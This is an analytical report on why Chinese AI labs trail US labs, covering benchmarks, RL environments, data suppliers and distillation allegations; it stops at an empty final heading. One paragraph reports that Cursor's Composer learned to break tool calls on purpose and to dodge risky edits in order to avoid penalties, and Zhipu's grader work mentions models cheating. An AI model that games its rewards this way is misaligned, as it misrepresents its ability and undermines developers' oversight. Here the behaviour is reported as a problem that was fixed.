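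US labs have also been releasing models more often. SemiAnalysis puts the average time between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open models now match an era's first leader sooner, but by then US labs have put out about as many new releases as before. Each of the newer releases may be a smaller improvement, so this doesn't show that the gap in capability has stayed the same.

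### Do the benchmarks measure what matters?

SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 may beat it on the company's own agent tests. They think this is partly because of Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. They add that a lab can easily raise its score on a public benchmark by building RL tasks that closely resemble it.

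In the study, GPT-5.2 also scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agent tests, but SemiAnalysis found Opus 4.5 better to use and says most experts think the agent era began with its release. Tests that rank these two models in the wrong order could also be wrong about when a Chinese model caught up with them.

SemiAnalysis also considers whether longer safety testing in the US makes Chinese models seem to catch up faster than they do. It replies that such delays aren't new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, while Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after Claude Mythos probably finished training. That is a fair defense of the trend, but the latest figure of 4.8 months could still understate the lag, because adding a 114-day delay would nearly double it. How long Anthropic had Opus 4.5 before releasing it isn't public.

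The study has two main interpretations. US labs may start each new era of RL and then lose most of their lead as others work out how they did it. Or Chinese labs may catch up quickly only on tests that are easy to train for, and remain further behind in ordinary use.

Coding benchmarks give some support to the second interpretation. Cursor built a private test from its engineers' real requests, and the median task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of the popular SWE-bench test. Cursor's instructions were also much shorter and vaguer, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, almost the same as GPT-5 at 74.9%, but the two were much further apart on more varied tasks. DeepSeek also found a lag in its internal evaluation of agents. In April 2026,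 it judged that V4 Pro was approaching the level of Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

But K3 did well on some tests that are harder to prepare for. It came second on Artificial Analysis' private test of office work. It also won a web-page contest in which developers didn't know which model had made each page, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A lab can train a model to make attractive web pages too, but people who prefer those pages are still getting something they want.

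K3's weaknesses also fit a pattern that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects described in February 2026, before its release. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expected open models to stay closest to closed models in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the answers. K3 trails the leading US labs' models by wide margins on Humanity's Last Exam and on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, improved greatly on command-line tasks but hardly at all in physics.

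Both interpretations therefore seem partly right. Chinese labs catch up fast once a US lab has shown that a kind of RL works and a program can score the attempts. They are slower where scoring is hard or where the model needs knowledge and reasoning that RL tasks don't supply. A US lead in those areas could come from pretraining as easily as from RL.

### Tokens per task

Two models can get the same score while one writes far more text to reach it. Labs can use RL to make a model more concise, so differences in token use may show an advantage that doesn't appear in the scores.

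OpenAI made large gains of this kind in 2025. In April, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2.

DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 usually needs more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce work of the same quality. Only a special version of V3.2, trained with a weaker penalty for long answers, matched Gemini on reasoning tests. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests by using more reasoning tokens, but DeepSeek still estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. K3 was also slower than Fable 5 on the private office tasks, though speed depends partly on the chips and software running the model.

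Chinese labs know how to train for concision as well. Moonshot gave K3 a token budget for each problem and a reward of −1 for exceeding it, then lowered the budget to train versions that used less effort. Cursor subtracts a penalty that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula simplifies to x / (1 + x). Going from one unit of effort to two raises the penalty by 0.17, while going from ten to eleven raises it by 0.008. The model learns to finish easy tasks quickly and to keep working on hard ones.

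K3 can also be cheaper despite being slow. genaiassembling reports that K3 got its score on the web-research test BrowseComp at half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol, and came within four points of Fable 5 on Moonshot's own coding test at 38% of the cost. Cost also depends on the price per token, so we can't tell from these figures which model wrote fewer tokens.

Even if US models clearly used fewer tokens, RL might not be the reason. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, apparently not because of RL, and that this may require larger models. A model that does more work per token needs fewer tokens. So although the evidence on tokens suggests that DeepSeek, at least, was further behind the frontier than its scores implied, it doesn't show why.

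### Learning from users

US labs may gain a more lasting advantage from RL on live user feedback. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that this is the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate. People use products such as Claude Code and Codex for their jobs, and their reactions show whether the model did what they wanted. Simulated tasks can reproduce a computer well, but they reproduce its user much less accurately.

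Cursor already trains this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks that the new version hasn't become worse on its tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because RL works best when the attempts come from the version of the model being trained.

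When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, this training made the model's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, which suggests code as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. ZenML reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

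Live training also gives the model new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained a broken tool call, so Composer learned to break a call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

The method is publicly known. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that reproduces Cursor's training loop. But a rival would not have enough people doing serious work with its model. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes a loop in which demanding users produce records of failures, the lab trains on them, and the better model attracts more such users. Published before K3 came out, the article described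 the US lead in coding agents as large, with no sign of closing.

So far this works better as a prediction than as an explanation of the existing US lead. Cursor's measured gains are modest, and Lambert presents live RL at the leading labs only as a possibility. Feedback will also become rarer as agents work alone for hours, though Cursor expects each response to be more informative. Chinese labs also have their own users to learn from.

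But Chinese labs that release their weights give up some of this feedback. When people use a Chinese model through another company's service, the lab that developed it normally doesn't see what they asked for or whether they were satisfied. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

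## What data do US labs have that Chinese labs lack?

US labs' strongest data advantage is probably their records of people using coding agents for real work, because nobody sells those records. US labs also seem to spend roughly ten times as much as Chinese labs on expert-written examples and RL environments, but Chinese labs can buy both from some of the same American suppliers or make their own. There is little sign that US labs are ahead in ordinary web text.

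### Web text and books

Chinese labs can collect text from the public web as easily as US labs, and don't seem to be short of it. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and USCC lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 36 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures. The USCC paper concludes that the US leads in the amount of high-quality training data, but its American example is Nvidia's Cosmos, a video model trained on 9,000 trillion tokens. Video tokens aren't comparable to text tokens, so this example doesn't show which country has more text.

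US labs have some private text. The USCC paper mentions search results, social media feeds, scientific publications, and microfilm and paper archives that labs have paid to digitize. Some Chinese developers, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, own similar material because they run enormous online platforms.

In Patel and Han's small training runs, better text helped more than better architectures and training algorithms. But they used only public datasets, which Chinese labs can use too. US labs may have better secret datasets. If they do, the advantage didn't show in Li's tests of factual knowledge, where DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to compare well with Claude Opus 4.6.

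### Examples written by experts

The web has plenty of finished legal memos and financial models, but few records of how someone produced them or how an expert would grade them. Labs pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to supply this missing data. SemiAnalysis describes contractors who design a task, write the expected solution, specify how to score an attempt and sometimes grade the model's work themselves. Scoring often uses a rubric, a checklist that another model can apply to each answer. For a tax return, a rubric might give one point for the right filing status and three for the right total.

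Scale AI used to be one of the largest suppliers, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several other labs stopped buying from it so that Meta wouldn't see what data they wanted. Surge, Mercor and Handshake took over much of the business. Contrary Research reports that Surge has more than a million labelers and experts, and that it has contracts with most of the leading labs.

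Most of the published spending figures are leaks, plans or estimates. The industry total in *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article on data suppliers, comes from investors and insiders. The news site ForkLog reports OpenAI's planned spending. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report of internal discussions at Anthropic. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, by Weinberg and Hornstein, draws on Mercor's financial documents. The Chinese figure comes from Forbes, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

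| Company or group | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI labs, 2025 | Spending on training data | Over $10 billion | *Feeding the machine* |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Planned spending on experts and RL environments | About $1 billion | ForkLog |
| OpenAI, 2030 | Planned spending on experts and RL environments | $8 billion | ForkLog |
| Anthropic, year from September 2025 | Spending on RL environments, as discussed | Over $1 billion | Barber and Denain |
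| Surge, as of January 2026 | Annual revenue | About $1 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | Gross revenue | $614 million | Weinberg and Hornstein |
| Six largest Chinese labs | Yearly spending with US data-labeling firms | About $500 million | EconoTimes |

The $10 billion total may be too high. Mercor took in about $360 million in 2025, judging by its revenue for the first half of 2026, which was 70% more than for all of 2025. Adding a billion for Surge gives only about a seventh of the total, and the rest would have to come from other suppliers and the labs' own teams. But the market is growing fast. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer at the investment firm Sequoia Capital put Mercor's annual revenue rate at about $2 billion, double the rate four months earlier.

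The six Chinese labs spend an average of about $83 million each with US firms, a twelfth of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2025. The gap in compute is similar, but the comparison is rough because the Chinese figure leaves out work the labs do themselves or buy in China, where wages are lower.

Data is also much cheaper than compute, so a Chinese lab would need far less money to match US spending on data than to match US spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

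### Can Chinese labs buy the same data?

Chinese labs already use some of the same data suppliers as US labs. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites a New York Post report that four major suppliers to US labs and the Pentagon also work with Chinese labs. SemiAnalysis thinks Surge sells to Moonshot and Zhipu. Appen also supplies Chinese labs, according to The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

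The US government may cut off this supply. Representative Michael McCaul has warned the four companies to stop working for China if they want US government contracts. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee listed American firms' sales of training data among their main findings. One of the suppliers got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, so it would lose little by giving up its Chinese customers.

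A ban would force Chinese labs to rely on a weaker domestic industry. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and asked where they got their data. His Interconnects article *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that they considered domestic suppliers fairly poor and often preferred to do the work themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford their own labeling teams, and researchers at other labs spend part of their time building training tasks. By July, Lambert was hearing more about an emerging Chinese data industry, though Interconnects still described it as far behind Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets". Chinese venture capitalists are funding companies to compete with American suppliers at lower prices.

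China has plenty of experts, but founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that finding them is easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they don't just paste in a chatbot's answers. That fits the complaints Lambert heard about the quality of Chinese suppliers, and it suggests that these suppliers will need some time to catch up. Chinese labs can also replace much of this expert work with the outputs of stronger models, which cost far less.

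### RL environments

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that had started selling RL environments by January 2026. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic way to score them. A seller might copy Airbnb's website, fill it with invented listings and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom home in a city on certain dates. A program then checks the answer. Labs use copies partly because they need to reset the site thousands of times, and partly because some companies, including Amazon, block AI agents from their real sites.

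A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, for a total of several million dollars. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000, and that most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Lambert has heard of US labs paying over $10 million for a single environment, which is hard to reconcile with the other prices unless the environment came with thousands of tasks.

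Chinese labs can afford these prices. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks that it extracted from GitHub. Buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. At $2,000 each, the billion dollars that Anthropic discussed would pay for half a million tasks, about 20 times as many as DeepSeek used.

US labs also sign exclusive contracts to keep environments away from competitors, paying four to five times the ordinary price. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer and signs an exclusive contract with it. Chinese labs can't buy those environments, though they may be able to buy or build similar ones.

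Cheap environments can cost a lab more than they save. Mechanize, which sells coding environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. If the model can cheat on a $500 task, the lab wastes that compute, which cost nearly five times as much as the task, and may teach the model to cheat.

Little public evidence shows how much a model gains from better environments. SemiAnalysis believes that bought environments "played a huge part" in the gains of Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6, but doesn't explain why. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has presented large gains from modest amounts of training, but his company sells environments. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by running RL across "hundreds of downstream domains", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the model became much better at command-line work. Moonshot also used much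 more compute for this training, so we can't tell how much the variety of tasks contributed. But the company clearly has environments for a wide range of work.

Chinese labs are also automating work that US labs pay people to do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Zhipu used AI agents to build environments for GLM-5.3 because it needed more than its developers could build. For each task, a separate agent checked that the task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Zhipu built this grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected both untouched and unfinished work. A grader could pass these checks and still miss clever cheating, so Zhipu also studied the model's attempts to cheat. If such methods work well, labs can get environments by using compute instead of paying experts, and their supply of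 environments will depend partly on how many chips they have.

Investors expect the sellers to last. Palazzolo reports in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that copies popular apps, is valued at $750 million. But in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, she doubts that such companies have lasting protection from competitors. If she is right, Chinese companies should be able to enter the business too.

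### How a usage record becomes a training task

A coding agent produces a detailed record each time someone uses it. The record can include the request, the state of the code, the agent's commands and edits, and what the person did with the result. According to SemiAnalysis, carefully selected user data let Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources. The records cost little to collect because customers already pay to use the product.

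The major US labs don't publish how they turn these records into tasks, but researchers have published a similar method for public code changes, called SWE-rebench. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program that charges Canadian customers the wrong tax. The agent fixes the tax but breaks refunds, and the developer repairs the code by hand. A lab could turn this session into a task as follows:

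1. Pick out the session because the developer had to correct the agent, which points to something the model does badly. Check that the lab has permission to use it, and remove names, passwords and other private details.
2. Restore the code to its state before the request, inside an isolated container. A model can read the project's files and write the instructions for installing it.
3. Use the developer's request as the prompt. If it was too vague for anyone to follow, add details from later in the conversation.
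4. Write tests based on the developer's repaired version. The tax test must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. The refund test must pass on both, so that the model can't fix one thing by breaking the other.
5. Delete any later versions of the code from the container, because the model could find the answer there.
6. Have the model try the task 64 or 128 times. Keep the task if some attempts succeed and others fail.

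The lab can then use the task to train this model and later ones. Cursor's live training instead turns the user's reaction directly into a reward for the current model.

This process will filter out most records. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 public code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, a yield of about 5%. The yield from usage records could be much lower, since many sessions end without a clear result. But a popular agent has many sessions. If 1% of ten million sessions became tasks, the lab would have 100,000 tasks, about four times as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2.

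Tasks from usage records should also be more realistic than tasks from public code. A public code change contains the finished work, but usually not the short, vague request that led to it or the mistakes an agent would make along the way.

Nobody openly sells records like these, and the closest thing on the market is private code. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Mercor has looked for startup founders willing to give it access to a large codebase in real use, and a few have agreed. SemiAnalysis believes buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their code. A lab can build realistic tasks from such code, but it still has to guess what people would ask an agent to do with it.

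We don't know how much usage records have contributed to the US lead. Google arguably has the richest records of office work, with hundreds of millions of people using its documents, spreadsheets and email. But in July 2026 its best model ranked behind one from Moonshot, which has a tiny fraction as many users. SemiAnalysis thinks Google has been slow to train on these records partly because of internal politics. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been quicker to use records from their coding agents.

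### Chinese labs' own users

Chinese labs have plenty of users. Lambert found that they all feared ByteDance because of its popular chatbot, Doubao. But ordinary chat is less useful for training a coding agent than records of professional programming. Most of the AI developers Lambert met in China were devoted to Claude, even though it is officially unavailable there. Some also used Moonshot's or Zhipu's coding tools, but all of them mentioned building with Claude. Some of the most demanding coding work in China is therefore done with an American product rather than a Chinese one. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic trains on any of that work.

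Labs that release open models also get feedback from developers around the world, who report problems, adapt the models and publish the results. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC. Lambert says this feedback is one reason companies such as Meituan, a delivery service, release their models. It helps labs find weaknesses, but bug reports and adapted models are less detailed than complete records of people's work, which stay with whoever runs the model.

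USCC also argues that China's factories and robots will produce industrial data that US labs can't easily match. The Chinese government encourages this by letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Such data could become important for robotics, but it does little to explain why Chinese models are behind in scientific computing or research physics today.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

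Labs almost never publish what happens when they leave out one kind of data, but Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. As it scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the RL mix. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

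It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
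| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The version with the security data gained 57 points over K3, and the version without it gained 48, so by this measure the data accounts for about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by failure rate, which was 9.5% with the data and 19% without it.

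But the test seems to be very small. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If there were only 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The ten-task improvement from K3 to the released model is too large to be chance.

So the model became much better at hacking without most of the hacking data. It probably learned a lot from ordinary programming, since finding a flaw means reading code closely and working out what it does. K3.1 Pro also had much more RL compute than K3, and Moonshot's figures don't separate the effect of that compute from that of the remaining data. K3's pretraining text presumably also included plenty of security material, and Moonshot didn't train a new base model without it.

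The result suggests that a lab can do without one narrow kind of data if it has plenty of closely related material. It is therefore poor evidence that data in general matters little. A Chinese lab that can't buy a particular American coding environment may lose very little, because it has many other coding tasks. It could lose more in areas such as medicine or experimental physics, where public material is a poorer substitute for an expert's work and programs can't easily check the answers.

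## How much have Chinese labs gained by training on US models' outputs?

Chinese labs have probably gained something from training on US models' outputs, a practice called distillation, but this is unlikely to explain most of their progress. The best public estimate is that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It helps most with abilities that a lab hasn't yet trained for itself. If distillation has shortened the Chinese lag by a few months, the underlying US advantage in data and reinforcement learning (RL) is larger than the lag suggests.

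### What a model can learn from another model's text

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this isn't possible through a paid interface to a US model, because the interface doesn't provide the right information. Customers get text, and the student learns to predict that text one token at a time, much as it does in pretraining. At each position, the two methods minimize different losses:

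with probabilities: loss = −Σ T(w) × ln S(w)

with text only: loss = −ln S(w*)

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the sum covers every possible token w, and w* is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 30%. A student trained on the probabilities learns both numbers at once. A student trained only on text would need about 100 samples from the same position to estimate the 60% to within about five points. The two losses are the same when averaged over many samples, so a lab can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text. DeepSeek and Moonshot do train on the teacher's probabilities, but they use their own specialist models as teachers.

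Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's interface doesn't show a model's full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Labs can try to reconstruct the reasoning, but they may miss the false starts and checks that led the teacher model to its answer.

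Agent work is easier to copy because the customer's own computer usually runs the commands. The customer can then record every action and its result, even if the model's thinking between actions is hidden. This may be one reason coding and tool use feature so heavily in the allegations against Chinese labs.

### Where it enters training

Labs mainly use a teacher's outputs before RL, in fine-tuning or in the mid-training stage that precedes it. Lambert says a typical fine-tuning dataset has on the order of a million prompts with good responses, and finding the prompts is now often the hardest part. He also thinks this stage explains why some Chinese models call themselves Claude, since a model that learns to predict Claude's text picks up its habitual phrases.

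These examples give RL more successes to reinforce. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries. If it makes eight attempts at each problem, as in the earlier GRPO example, less than 1% of the groups of attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If copying a teacher raises its success rate to 10%, 57% of the groups will contain at least one success.

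The teacher's text is much less useful during RL itself, because the algorithm needs the student's own attempts. A stronger model can still grade those attempts, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Anthropic also says labs use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL.

Lambert doubts that grading by Claude has mattered much, because such graders are unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use at that scale. But the cost may not be prohibitive. Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes for Kimi K3. If each held one attempt of 100,000 tokens, having Claude Opus 4.8 read them all would cost about $25 million at $5 per million tokens. However, it would take 15 times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

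### The allegations

The accusations began with OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had taken reasoning traces to train R1, and a House committee concluded in 2025 that this kind of distillation was "highly likely", according to testimony by Mahmood (2026). On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba too, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank.

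This table gives Anthropic's counts. The last column uses Lambert's assumption that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Company | Exchanges | What they targeted | Implied tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 |
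| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 |

Anthropic says it traced each of the three campaigns it described in February to a specific lab with high confidence. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the issue and has long supported export controls. On the other hand, it can see only activity on its own service, so its counts leave out any distillation of GPT or Gemini models and any campaigns it failed to detect.

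OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that all three US companies considered it a breach of their terms of service. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in an April memo that distilled products could appear to match US models "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost", as ASIS International reports. In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

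### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, a week after Moonshot announced K3, Kratsios made his most specific accusation, that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and pointed out that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted.

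Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 first came out on June 9, 37 days before K3 by scaling01's count. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Fable, so July 1 may be when Anthropic made it available again. Moonshot couldn't have pretrained K3 in 37 days either, but distillation mostly happens later in training, and a lab could plausibly add a batch of new examples in a few weeks.

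It is unclear whether Moonshot did so. Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. He notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index is right on the earlier trend for Chinese models, which suggests that Fable gave K3 no unusual boost. The trend could still include a steady benefit from distilling earlier US models. Five months before K3 came out, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using those earlier models, and Xian's reply doesn't address them.

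### What Reuters found

The broadest evidence about distillation in China comes from Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 17, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

Some of the projects were small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a third project, GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents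 on a programming problem, and researchers used them to help train a smaller model to write similar plans.

The documents show that distilling US models is common and fairly open in China. They don't show how much it contributed to the best Chinese models, since the examples Reuters describes mostly concern small models or narrow skills. China's government encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through its factories, but the documents contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

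Officials and insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

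US labs also train on the outputs of other models, including Chinese models. Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. But distillation narrows a gap only if the trailing labs gain more from it than the leading ones do. A lab at the frontier has less to gain because it has no better model to learn from, except perhaps an unreleased one of its own.

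### How much compute does distillation save?

DeepSeek ran the best public experiment, with its own model as the teacher. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
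| Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME and about nine on GPQA. It uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1 but has only about a twentieth as many in total. Smaller students fell further behind, especially on the harder tests.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek also reports running large-scale RL on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1's examples. The model scored 47% on AIME, far below the 72.6% it reached through distillation. So for a fairly small model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than RL. Chinese flagship models are far larger and closer in ability to the models they learn from, so they probably gain less from distillation.

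Epoch AI compared the distilled models with ordinary ones and estimated that distillation had cut the pretraining compute needed by several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Such different results suggest that distillation saves far more compute on some skills than on others, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its recipe included other improvements besides distillation, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

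Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3's figure measures tokens saved and the mini models' figure measures parameters saved, and neither converts easily into compute. The mini models also do worse on tests of factual recall, so overall ratings may not fully reflect what they lost.

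Chinese labs seem to have had enough data. DeepSeek's experiment used about 4 billion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion, which he says could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He compares this with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3.

The data would also have been cheap. At Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million, a small fraction of what the largest Chinese labs reportedly pay US data-labeling firms each year. Millidge suspects that Chinese labs distill from models rather than hire experts because distillation is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

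A lot of data doesn't guarantee a large gain. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, and Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest one. Open-dataset teams have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

Labs that distilled more from Claude, by Anthropic's counts, haven't consistently built better models. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but it had no model in the top seven of Lambert's July ranking, where Moonshot's K3 came third. Zhipu ranked fifth and isn't among the four companies Anthropic accused. DeepSeek built one of the strongest Chinese models of the spring after only 150,000 known exchanges. This is weak evidence, because it covers few labs and has no counts for GPT or Gemini, but it suggests that how a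 lab uses the data matters more than how much it collects.

### The case that the effect is small

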